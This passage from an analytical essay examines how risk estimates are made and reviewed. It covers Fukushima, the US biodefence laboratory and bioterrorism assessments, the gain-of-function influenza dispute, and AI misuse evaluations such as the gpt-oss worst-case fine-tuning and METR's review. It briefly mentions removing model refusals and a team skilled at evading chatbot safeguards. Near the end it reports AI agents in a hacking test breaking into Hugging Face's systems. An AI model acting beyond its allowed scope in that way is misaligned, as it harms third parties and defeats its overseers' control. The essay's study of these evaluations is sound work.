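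Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that nobody can ever be liable on this reasoning, since tsunamis are still unpredictable. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* quotes him and reports that the shareholders planned to appeal. The High Court had partly anticipated his objection, writing that, after Fukushima, courts should accept a less specific warning as enough to create a duty.

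### Judging the decision without the disaster

The disaster makes Muto's decision look worse than it could have in 2008. At 1 in 500 a year, the chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima during a three-year study was about 0.6 per cent. The delay would most likely have passed without one, and few people would remember it. The disaster also did not prove the assessment right, because the assessment had not predicted an earthquake of that size. The Headquarters had graded forecasts for 18 earthquakes by 2003, and a fair test of its methods would have to include the ones that have not happened.

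The case for precautions rested on what TEPCO could have known beforehand, so three years without a large tsunami would not have shown that the delay was wise. In 2009 TEPCO commissioned a new probability study, which used the 2008 poll. The study estimated that a 10-metre tsunami would occur at reactor 4 slightly less than once in 10,000 years, about ten times the frequency estimated in 2004. The report arrived in late March 2011, after the accident. The High Court warned against comparing such figures directly with safety targets for reactor damage, because a wave doesn't always wreck a reactor. At this plant, however, the judges had accepted that a wave about a metre above the ground could disable all the power supplies, so the probability of such a wave and the probability of reactor damage may have been close.

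TEPCO could also have reported the number without deciding whether the seismologists were right. In a separate opinion in the 2025 criminal case, Justice Kusano wrote that the company had a duty to report it promptly, even though experts disagreed about the assessment. The regulator could then have ordered defences. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until it met the standards, so reactors 1 to 4 might all have been shut by March 2011. Kusano cautioned that the state might not have given the order. The court could not rule on the failure to report because the prosecution had not charged the executives with it.

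## Laboratory leaks and bioterrorism before review panels, 2006 to 2016

Between 2006 and 2016, American officials commissioned several risk estimates that depended on human behaviour, and outside reviewers examined them closely. Terrorists can look at a defence and attack somewhere else, whereas building a sea wall doesn't change how often earthquakes happen. A tired laboratory worker can also skip the step that a safety calculation relies on.

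### Treating attackers as chance

The Department of Homeland Security finished its first risk assessment of bioterrorism on 31 January 2006 and issued the report that October, according to the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies. The Department's analysts compared 28 biological agents using an event tree, a branching diagram also used in reactor studies. The branches represented both chance events, such as police intercepting a plot, and attackers' decisions, such as which agent and target to choose. The analysts assigned probabilities to the branches, often relying on specialists' judgement because there were so few attacks to count.

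The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and models far more detailed than the data behind them. The panel advised the Department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

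Complexity makes this kind of estimate hard to check. A hypothetical tree with 15 branching points and three branches at each has more than 14 million paths, too many for any reviewer to read. A specialist who supplies a probability for the twelfth branching point has to imagine that eleven earlier events have already happened, yet the computer will still produce a precise-looking ranking.

The Department had also reported each agent's risk as a share of the total. The panel objected that this hid information decision-makers needed, since an agent can account for 40 per cent of a small total risk or a large one.

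Another objection was that the analysts had treated terrorists' decisions like pump failures. In an invented example, attackers can choose between attack A, which kills an average of 100 people per attempt, and attack B, which kills 60. Specialists think attackers would choose A 80 per cent of the time. The government can afford one of two defences.

| Defence | Average deaths from A | Average deaths from B | Result if attackers choose A 80 per cent of the time | Result if attackers see the defence and choose the deadlier attack |
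|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 92 | 100 |
| Mostly against A | 10 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Against both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Defending against A looks better in the event tree because the analysts keep the 80 per cent fixed even after the defence has made A nearly useless. But attackers who notice will switch to B, and then defending against both is better.

To model attackers who adapt, an analyst first finds the attack that would best serve the attackers' aims against each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the least harm. The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the average deaths per attempt, however attackers choose between A and B. This bound is limited because the analyst still has to estimate the deaths from each attack, identify attacks other than A and B, and estimate how many groups will attempt an attack.

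Real attackers may also be badly informed. Suppose they notice the defence with probability q and otherwise keep choosing A. The defence against A then leaves 60q + 10(1 − q) expected deaths, which is below 40 only if q is below 60 per cent. Intelligence officers may not know q either, but they can discuss what a group is likely to find out.

The Department of Homeland Security (2008) prepared a technical reply to the draft review. The specialists named in its attachments include John Garrick, co-author of the 1981 paper on the definition of risk. Putting probabilities on attackers' choices can reasonably be justified, because a probability can describe what officials don't know without implying that terrorists choose at random. The 80 per cent may have been a fair summary of officials' ignorance before anyone built the defence, but it is a mistake to keep using it afterwards. In its public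 response, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the Department promised to incorporate what was credible and substantiated.

### A 70 per cent chance that nobody had added up

Meanwhile, the Department was planning a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other animal diseases. It would replace an old laboratory on Plum Island, which is uninhabited, in New York State. The United States had been free of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929 and had not permitted research on the live virus on the mainland since 1937. About a tenth of the country's cattle lived within 200 miles of the new site.

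Congress's auditors had criticised the Department's analysis of how the disease might spread. Congress then barred spending on construction until the Department had written a risk assessment for the site and the National Research Council had reviewed it. In March 2010, the council's panel warned that the work plan missed possible escape routes such as waste water and contaminated objects. The Department accepted most of the advice and delivered the assessment in June.

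The Department concluded that the laboratory posed "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus entering the country in some other way. It had not estimated that other risk, so the comparison meant little. It had also estimated the chance of escape for separate scenarios without combining them over the laboratory's planned life of 50 years. In the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the panel combined the Department's own estimates and found a nearly 70 per cent chance over the 50 years, or about 2.4 per cent a year, of a release that would cause infection outside the laboratory and cost $9 billion to $50 billion.

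The two riskiest scenarios were virus leaving on contaminated objects and virus leaving in the airways of a worker who had worn no respirator. The panel did not adopt 70 per cent as its own estimate, and it thought the true risk could well be higher. The Department had left out the cleaning of large animal pens, which throws virus into the air, and overlooked the veterinary college next door, where sick animals come and go. The panel also did not believe the Department's assumption that officials could cull 120 to 720 herds a day in an outbreak.

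### Why the panel distrusted 0.11 per cent

Congress ordered a revision, which the Department delivered in February 2012. Its analysts combined 142 possible events and put the chance of a release over 50 years at about 0.11 per cent, or 1 in 46,000 a year. The estimated yearly risk had fallen about 1,100-fold in under two years, and the laboratory had not yet been built.

The risk from everyday operations had fallen even further. KCUR's *Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release* (2012) quotes a Kansas State University official who put the risk without tornadoes and earthquakes at 0.008 per cent. If that figure also covers 50 years, the yearly risk from operations was about 15,000 times lower than in 2010.

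A second panel considered the revision a substantial improvement, with more conventional methods and clearer descriptions. It accepted the method but rejected many of the inputs, and its report, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), calls the revision "technically inadequate in critical respects".

| Input | The Department's assumption in 2012 | The panel's view |
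|---|---|---|
| Building | A more complete design than in 2010 | The design looked sound and may explain some of the fall |
| Respirators | Workers near infected animals always wear them, and 2.5 per cent fail | A study cited for this rate had found about 75 per cent, among workers after a hurricane |
| Human error | On at least one escape route, several times rarer than in similar laboratories | Little justification |
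| Virus available to escape | For some procedures, a concentration at least 100 times too low | The analysts had ignored decades of later research |
| Links between failures | None | Failures can depend on each other, which probably makes a release more likely |
| Response to an outbreak | Much better plans and tools by 2020 | Many did not yet exist |

The panel found that many of the inputs the Department had described as conservative were optimistic. It warned of the reverse of the stacking problem, in which three inputs that are each ten times too low make the result 1,000 times too low.

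The first assessment had attributed about half of the 70 per cent to workers without respirators, and the National Research Council suspected that the Department had introduced the respirator rule for that reason. Other foot-and-mouth laboratories did not require respirators. In experiments with a couple of strains, showering and changing clothes had been enough to stop workers carrying the virus to other animals. If that holds for other strains, the analysts overestimated the risk from this route in 2010, and part of the fall in the estimate was justified even though the reasoning behind it was poor.

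Some of the errors also made the risk look too high. The Department's analysts estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely as operational failures to cause a release. For earthquakes, they had used slow shaking that mainly affects taller buildings, which raised the frequency by a factor of perhaps 20. They also allowed too little for the building's strength. If the estimate for natural hazards was 20 times too high and the one for operations 20 times too low, the total would still be 0.11 per cent, but operational failures would be about 20 times as likely as natural hazards to cause a release. A manager who trusted the assessment would then spend money on strengthening walls that should go on training.

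The analysts' averaging method also had a mathematical problem. For uncertain inputs such as the amount of virus, they calculated results at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile, then averaged them with weights of 5, 90 and 5 per cent. The panel called this purely ad hoc. If an input follows a lognormal distribution and its 95th percentile is 100 times its median, its true average is about 50 times the median, but the Department's weights give about 6 times the median.

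The panel said such tiny risks were inconsistent with experience of most complex industrial systems. Few comparable laboratories existed to check against, but one of them, the Pirbright site in England, had an escape in 2007. Foot-and-mouth virus got out, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. If similar laboratories had operated for a combined 1,000 years, each with a 1 in 46,000 risk of an escape per year, the chance of at least one escape would have been about 2 per cent. Pirbright was older and the Kansas design was better, but the Department needed to show that it was better by enough to justify such a low estimate.

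Congress had not asked the panel for its own estimate, and the panel had only four months, so it gave Congress good reasons to doubt both existing figures but did not offer a replacement. It also stressed that flaws in the assessment did not mean the building itself was flawed. The government went ahead with the laboratory, which officially opened in 2023.

### What the reviewers asked for

Most of the panel's requests were meant to make the estimate checkable. It asked how the analysts had searched the scientific literature and why they had chosen one value when sources disagreed. Many inputs rested on a single reference or an outdated one, and at times the analysts had picked the lowest available value without saying why. In many places the panel could not reproduce the results. Because there were hundreds of inputs, it could examine only a sample of the event trees, so the inputs it did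 not mention were not necessarily sound.

It also called for a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change an input across its plausible range and report how far the result moves. In an invented example, a laboratory's estimated risk is 1 in 50,000 a year. Doubling the assumed frequency of power cuts raises it to 1 in 49,000, while using another laboratory's human-error rate raises it to 1 in 2,000. Reviewers then know to spend their time on human error. Analysts should also change inputs together when they might share a cause, because changing them one at a time can't show their combined effect.

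The National Research Council also complained that the Department had measured only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If a machine is known to fail once in 100 uses, a simulation can represent the chance that it will fail tomorrow. But if nobody knows whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, running the same simulation for longer won't reduce that uncertainty. The Department had hardly considered this second kind of uncertainty, or the large differences in quality between its data sources. A table marking each input as measured, borrowed from a similar case, or judged by a specialist would have given the panel much of the information it wanted.

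A simulation with too few runs can also miss rare combinations of failures. The Department's analysts reported 1,000 runs. A combination that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000.

### Once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion

In the dispute over influenza research, the two sides tried to estimate nearly the same risk, but their results differed by a factor of millions. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, led one of the teams that had enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Supporters of such work hoped it would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

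Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Their calculation went as follows:

1. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections of workers in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
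2. If a worker caught a flu strain that spreads easily between people, the chance that it would escape control and spread widely was between 5 and 60 per cent, according to various models.
3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic.
4. Multiplying that by the deaths in such a pandemic gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

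The last range implies a pandemic that kills between 20 million and 1.4 billion people. Its upper end depends on a death rate of about 60 per cent, the rate among recorded human cases of H5N1. Doctors are more likely to record severe cases than mild ones, and a strain might become less deadly as it became better at spreading. The figure of 1.4 million combines the most pessimistic model of spread with the most pessimistic death rate, so it is not a best estimate.

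As a check, Lipsitch and Inglesby used records from the laboratories of a US government institute, where three workers had been infected in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker-year. The two rates are similar in size, but this one is per worker and the other is per laboratory, which can employ one full-time worker or twenty.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected to the first step because none of the four infections involved a virus, and because his own laboratory had far more protection than an ordinary high-containment one. He objected to the second because his staff were vaccinated against H5N1, had access to antiviral drugs, and could be isolated after an accident. He also doubted that a virus able to spread between ferrets would necessarily spread between people or kill so many of them. He estimated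 that an infection in his laboratory would lead to an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

The lower figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, 0.01 per cent, means once in 10,000 years. Fouchier's estimate is more than three million times smaller, a gap that six or seven successive tenfold reductions would produce. Each reduction is easy to accept on its own, since better containment might well cut infections tenfold, and training and a vaccine might each do the same.

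The infection records support very little of the reduction. By the rule of three, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent a year, barely below the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier rejected. The real limit is higher, because not all of those laboratories worked with viruses. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from judgements about how well the precautions work, and from multiplying their estimated effects as if the precautions fail independently.

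Laboratory workers may not know that they are handling a dangerous virus, in which case they will not take the precautions meant for it. In early 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Suppose that one infection in 1,000 happens in this way, that the annual chance of an infection is 0.15 per cent, and that the chance of it spreading is 5 per cent. The annual risk from this route alone is then 0.0015 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about once in 13 million years. That is still very rare, but about 2,500 times Fouchier's estimate.

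Fouchier was right that a regulator deciding about one laboratory should consider that laboratory's precautions, and an average across ordinary laboratories may well overstate its risk. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is easier to use. A reader who thinks Rotterdam is 100 times safer than average can divide their result by 100 and get a risk of between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. To accept Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years, the reader has to believe that nobody has overlooked anything. Ord and colleagues had identified the same problem in the collider reviews.

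### Reporting ratios

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this research and called for a study of its risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess these for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Gryphon's 2016 report mostly estimated how much riskier work with a modified strain would be than the same work with a natural one, instead of estimating either risk outright.

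The reason was the shortage of data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and how often those mistakes lead to infection. Calculating the ratio of two risks can avoid the need for these data. Suppose that a modified strain is three times as likely as the natural one to cause an outbreak after a worker is infected, and that the outbreak would kill five times as many people. If workers are equally likely to be infected with either strain, the modified strain carries 15 times the risk, whether infections happen once in 100 years or once in 10,000, because the infection rate cancels out.

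This is a sensible way to decide which experiments need the most scrutiny, which is what the advisory board had to do. In May 2016 it recommended extra oversight for the small subset of studies likely to produce a pathogen that could both spread widely among people and cause severe disease. The board could identify these studies without knowing how often laboratory workers are infected.

A ratio is much less useful for deciding whether to allow an experiment at all. If work with the modified strain causes 15 times as many expected deaths as work with the natural strain, that could mean 0.015 deaths a year instead of 0.001, or 1,500 instead of 100. The 2008 panel had made a similar complaint when the Department reported each agent's share of an unstated total. The infection rate also no longer cancels out of the ratio if laboratories take more care with the modified strain or do more experiments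 with it.

Even a comparative study needs some estimates of how likely equipment and people are to fail. Gryphon Scientific's *Detailed Descriptions of the Fault Tree Analyses* (2024) describes how the company represented failure rates in a model of laboratory accidents. Where the company had a typical value and a range, it used a triangular distribution, which peaks at the typical value and falls to zero at both ends of the range. If the range was wider than a factor of ten, it used a logarithmic scale.

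The choice of scale can change the estimate substantially. Suppose an analyst knows only that a failure rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Spreading the probability evenly over an ordinary scale gives an average of about 1 in 2,000, while spreading it evenly over a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 4,700. Switching to the logarithmic scale more than halves the estimated rate, with no new information about the equipment. Gryphon Scientific states its rule, so a reviewer can try the other scale. It also cites the Department's 2012 Kansas assessment, whose failure rates the National Research Council had called overly optimistic.

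## Capability tests as a ceiling on AI misuse, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI ran an experiment with its GPT-4 model to test whether AI could help people create biological threats. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had compared modified and natural influenza strains in 2016, wrote the tasks. Nobody was known to have used such a model in a biological attack, so there were no cases to count.

Developers therefore measured things that come before harm. They can measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Testing the model alone on exam questions is cheaper and safer but provides less evidence about harm.

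In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy with capability thresholds now called High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic has a similar policy. If a model's best performance stays below the threshold, the developer can treat that performance as a ceiling on what misusers could get out of the model.

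### Two experiments from January 2024

RAND, an American research institute, asked teams to play the attackers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 main teams of three people, each with seven weeks to write a plan for one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The final score was the square root of the biology score times the operations score, so a plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3, not the ordinary average of 5.

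Teams without a chatbot averaged 3.52 and teams with one averaged 3.30. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots could not help plan such an attack.

A test with only twelve teams gives a weak ceiling on misuse. The published scores give a 95 per cent range for the chatbots' effect, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The upper bound is therefore about 0.8 points, and nobody knew whether an improvement of that size would matter. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards.

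The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than the chatbots. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with chatbots to one scenario. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots and came last and third from last of the 15 teams. The third was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards and came first with 5.24, but its members credited the scientific literature more than the chatbot. The experts also did not discuss its plan jointly, a step that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. With the same reduction, its score would have been below the best main team's 5.11.

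Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND may have overstated its result, because the teams only wrote plans. Mouton and colleagues had already acknowledged that limit and stated that they did not measure how far the chatbots were from being useful.

OpenAI published its own experiment the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The biologists got a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and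 0.25 points higher for the students.

OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant, but that result depended on how it corrected for multiple comparisons. An analyst who makes many comparisons will find some differences by luck, so the usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, which lowers the required p-value from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

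The correction guards against false alarms, but OpenAI wanted a warning system and wrote that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm. The experiment was likely to miss all but very large effects. For example, if scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing 25 people with GPT-4 to 25 without would usually detect a gain under that correction only if the true gain were more than 2 points.

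OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8. More people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI had no agreed way to decide how large an increase would be dangerous.

Experiments like this are expensive, and each one teaches another group of people about biological threats. When OpenAI had to assess its own downloadable model 18 months later, it tested the model alone and used human experts only to provide comparison scores.

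### Counting only the added risk

That model was open-weight, which means the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download it, change it and run it privately, and the developer can't take it back.

The main argument about how to judge such releases came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the relevant question is marginal risk. A model that repeats what is already on Wikipedia adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. They asked analysts to do six things:

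1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Their approach favoured openness in some cases but not others. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

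The argument is right that withholding a model doesn't prevent harm that would happen anyway, but the argument is easy to misuse. Before a release there can be no record of harm from it, so "no evidence of added risk" may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. The baseline also rises with every release.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They gave software flaws a low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly favour attackers. They stated these assumptions, so a reader in 2026 knows what to recheck.

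### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes and published a study of the worst that attackers might do with the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that developers of other open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Attackers can remove those refusals, so the team trained gpt-oss further to perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested the result.

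The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Excluding attackers who could is reasonable for a study of added risk, because they would have less need of OpenAI's model.

"Worst case" covers less here than it did in the reactor studies. The study addresses only part of P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, in the formula N × P × H. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how many people would try or how many would die.

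The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models. All the results are for gpt-oss after the further training.

| Test | Human score for comparison | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating biological threats | About 20 per cent (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40 per cent (average) | Above |
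| Know-how that is hard to find in print | 63 per cent (a strong expert), 80 per cent (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42 per cent (median expert), 54 per cent (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4 per cent (a strong expert) | Below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | 3 points below OpenAI's o3 |
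| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | No successes without help |

A "strong expert" is one who does better than 80 per cent of the experts tested. In the model card, OpenAI gave 54 per cent as the consensus score for ProtocolQA, but Wallace and colleagues gave it as the score of a strong expert. This slip doesn't change the result, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

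One of the two kinds of comparison case OpenAI used was o3, an earlier model that it offered only through its own services and had judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss one point better than o3 on hard-to-find know-how and worse on their other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same. OpenAI reasoned that if o3 is below High and gpt-oss is no better overall, gpt-oss is below High too. This depends on OpenAI having been right about o3, which had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests.

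Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests at least one of the three came close to gpt-oss, and they called the added risk small. But they did not give those models the same further training or tools, so the baseline they used to measure the added risk understated what those models could do.

That error probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. In an invented example, gpt-oss scores 50 before the further training and 60 after it, while a rival without that training scores 52. The measured gap is 8 points, but if the same training would also raise the rival's score by 10, the rival would be 2 points ahead. The actual rivals might have gained less than gpt-oss, but nobody tested that. Understating the baseline also hides how dangerous existing open models already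 were.

The results were not all reassuring. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures the models could not have seen online, gpt-oss clearly beat all three rivals even without the further training, though tools may explain some of the gap. The baseline also depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as the main comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study and lowered the estimated added risk of gpt-oss, which had not itself changed. SecureBio had already finished its tests and did not include the two newer models in its comparisons.

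The zeros on the simulated networks also prove less than they seem to. OpenAI ran each test 30 times. By the rule of three, no successes in 30 tries gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent per try. At that rate, an attacker who could make 12 independent tries would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may well be zero, and the basic failures Wallace and colleagues described, such as giving up too early, are better evidence of weakness than the count.

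OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

### What METR could review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method. One of them was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which published its account that October (METR, 2025). OpenAI had given the reviewers an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session.

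OpenAI would consider only recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, concerned capability elicitation or additional tests, and were feasible within 14 business days with data it could get. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. These limits made the review quick enough to influence the study, but they excluded slower work, such as a new trial with human participants.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Seven were about elicitation, six were about additional tests, three were requests for information and one was a suggested safeguard. METR says OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight (five on elicitation, two on tests and one on information). OpenAI's model card also reports nine adopted, but out of the 12 urgent recommendations among the 22 that all the reviewers made.

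METR considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed. It had asked what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. o3 had beaten the experts on every biology test except ProtocolQA, so that one test might determine the rating. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflected real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope.

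OpenAI first told METR that it decided by "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning pass marks it had written down in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. It never showed them to METR or explained how it chose them.

METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured gpt-oss, but not whether the scores were low enough. The panel that reviewed the Kansas animal-disease laboratory could recombine the government's own figures, but METR had no comparable data. As a practical compromise, METR suggested that developers regularly update their thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each round of tests.

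METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve its text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a passage comparing the published study with the earlier draft. It disclosed this and wrote that its conclusions had not changed.

### When a low score is a ceiling

A low score limits the risk only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, the tests covered the skills an attacker would need, and no real attacker is stronger than the assumed one. Elicitation in the gpt-oss study was strong by the standards of 2025, but OpenAI's model card still described the hacking scores as probable "lower bounds on model capability", since better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. Such scores can serve as an upper bound on risk only with an added margin for what the testers missed.

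A panel could ask for that margin. Suppose the threshold is 54, a model scores 45, and further training accounted for 8 of those 45 points. If an attacker found improvements worth another 8, the model would reach 53. The developer could still say that the model was below the threshold, but the panel would know that such an attacker could bring it within one point.

Coverage is harder to judge because most of the biology tests used harmless questions about skills that the designers thought an attacker would need. A model's failure on such a test is reassuring only if the attacker needs the skill and can't get it from another person. A trained biologist may be able to find the error in a laboratory procedure without help, so the ceiling applies mainly to novices. In the 2024 experiment, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but only the biologists had the version that didn't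 refuse.

The ceiling also depends on the attacker the study assumed. METR noted that the study did not cover a better-resourced biology start-up, which might retrain the model heavily for legitimate purposes and then publish the result for others to build on. People will also still have copies of gpt-oss when computing is cheaper and training methods are better, so a ceiling measured in 2025 may not hold for long.

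If a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in each of the three conditions, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. That leaves a 27 per cent chance that the ceiling fails. This is not the chance of an attack, because someone who wants to use an ability above the threshold would still have to get access to it and succeed.

A test also stops being a ceiling once models do very well on it. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

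High scores, conversely, do not prove that harm will follow. OpenAI found in 2024 that a quick internet search could already turn up step-by-step instructions for biological threats, yet bioterrorism remained rare. It took this to suggest that laboratory access and practical skill were the more likely obstacles. Mouton and colleagues cited a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 involved a biological weapon. They give this as 0.0001 per cent, but it is about 0.02 per cent. A model that beats experts on a written test has matched only one of their abilities, and laboratory trials in 2025 and 2026 then examined how much that helps novices do laboratory work.

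### Adding safeguards without proof

By 2025 the leading models were scoring too high for their developers to call them safe but had not been shown to be dangerous. Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act on this, with Claude Opus 4 in May. Its policy requires stronger safeguards when a model can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also requires them when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below that threshold.

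In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the relevant tests. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these protections, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

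Kenneth Downes had used a similar standard at Brookhaven in the 1960s to determine the size of the imagined disaster. Anthropic used it only to decide whether to add protection, which is a better use because a company can remove protection that proves needless. The new safeguards included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers. Anthropic expected the filters to require a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate questions.

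OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High in biology while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI used almost the same wording for its next major model, GPT-5. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025).

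The gpt-oss decision came less than three weeks after ChatGPT agent, under the same framework. OpenAI could be cautious about ChatGPT agent by adding filters, watching for misuse and tightening the filters later. It couldn't rely on such protections for gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. Since OpenAI couldn't correct a wrong ceiling after release, as it could with a closed model, reviewers had more reason to see the thresholds for gpt-oss than for any of the others.

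The largest precautionary step so far concerned Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored the rest.

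OpenAI was already dealing with another incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The incident showed that a ceiling based on an assumed attacker can miss some harm, because here the model did the damage without an attacker. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

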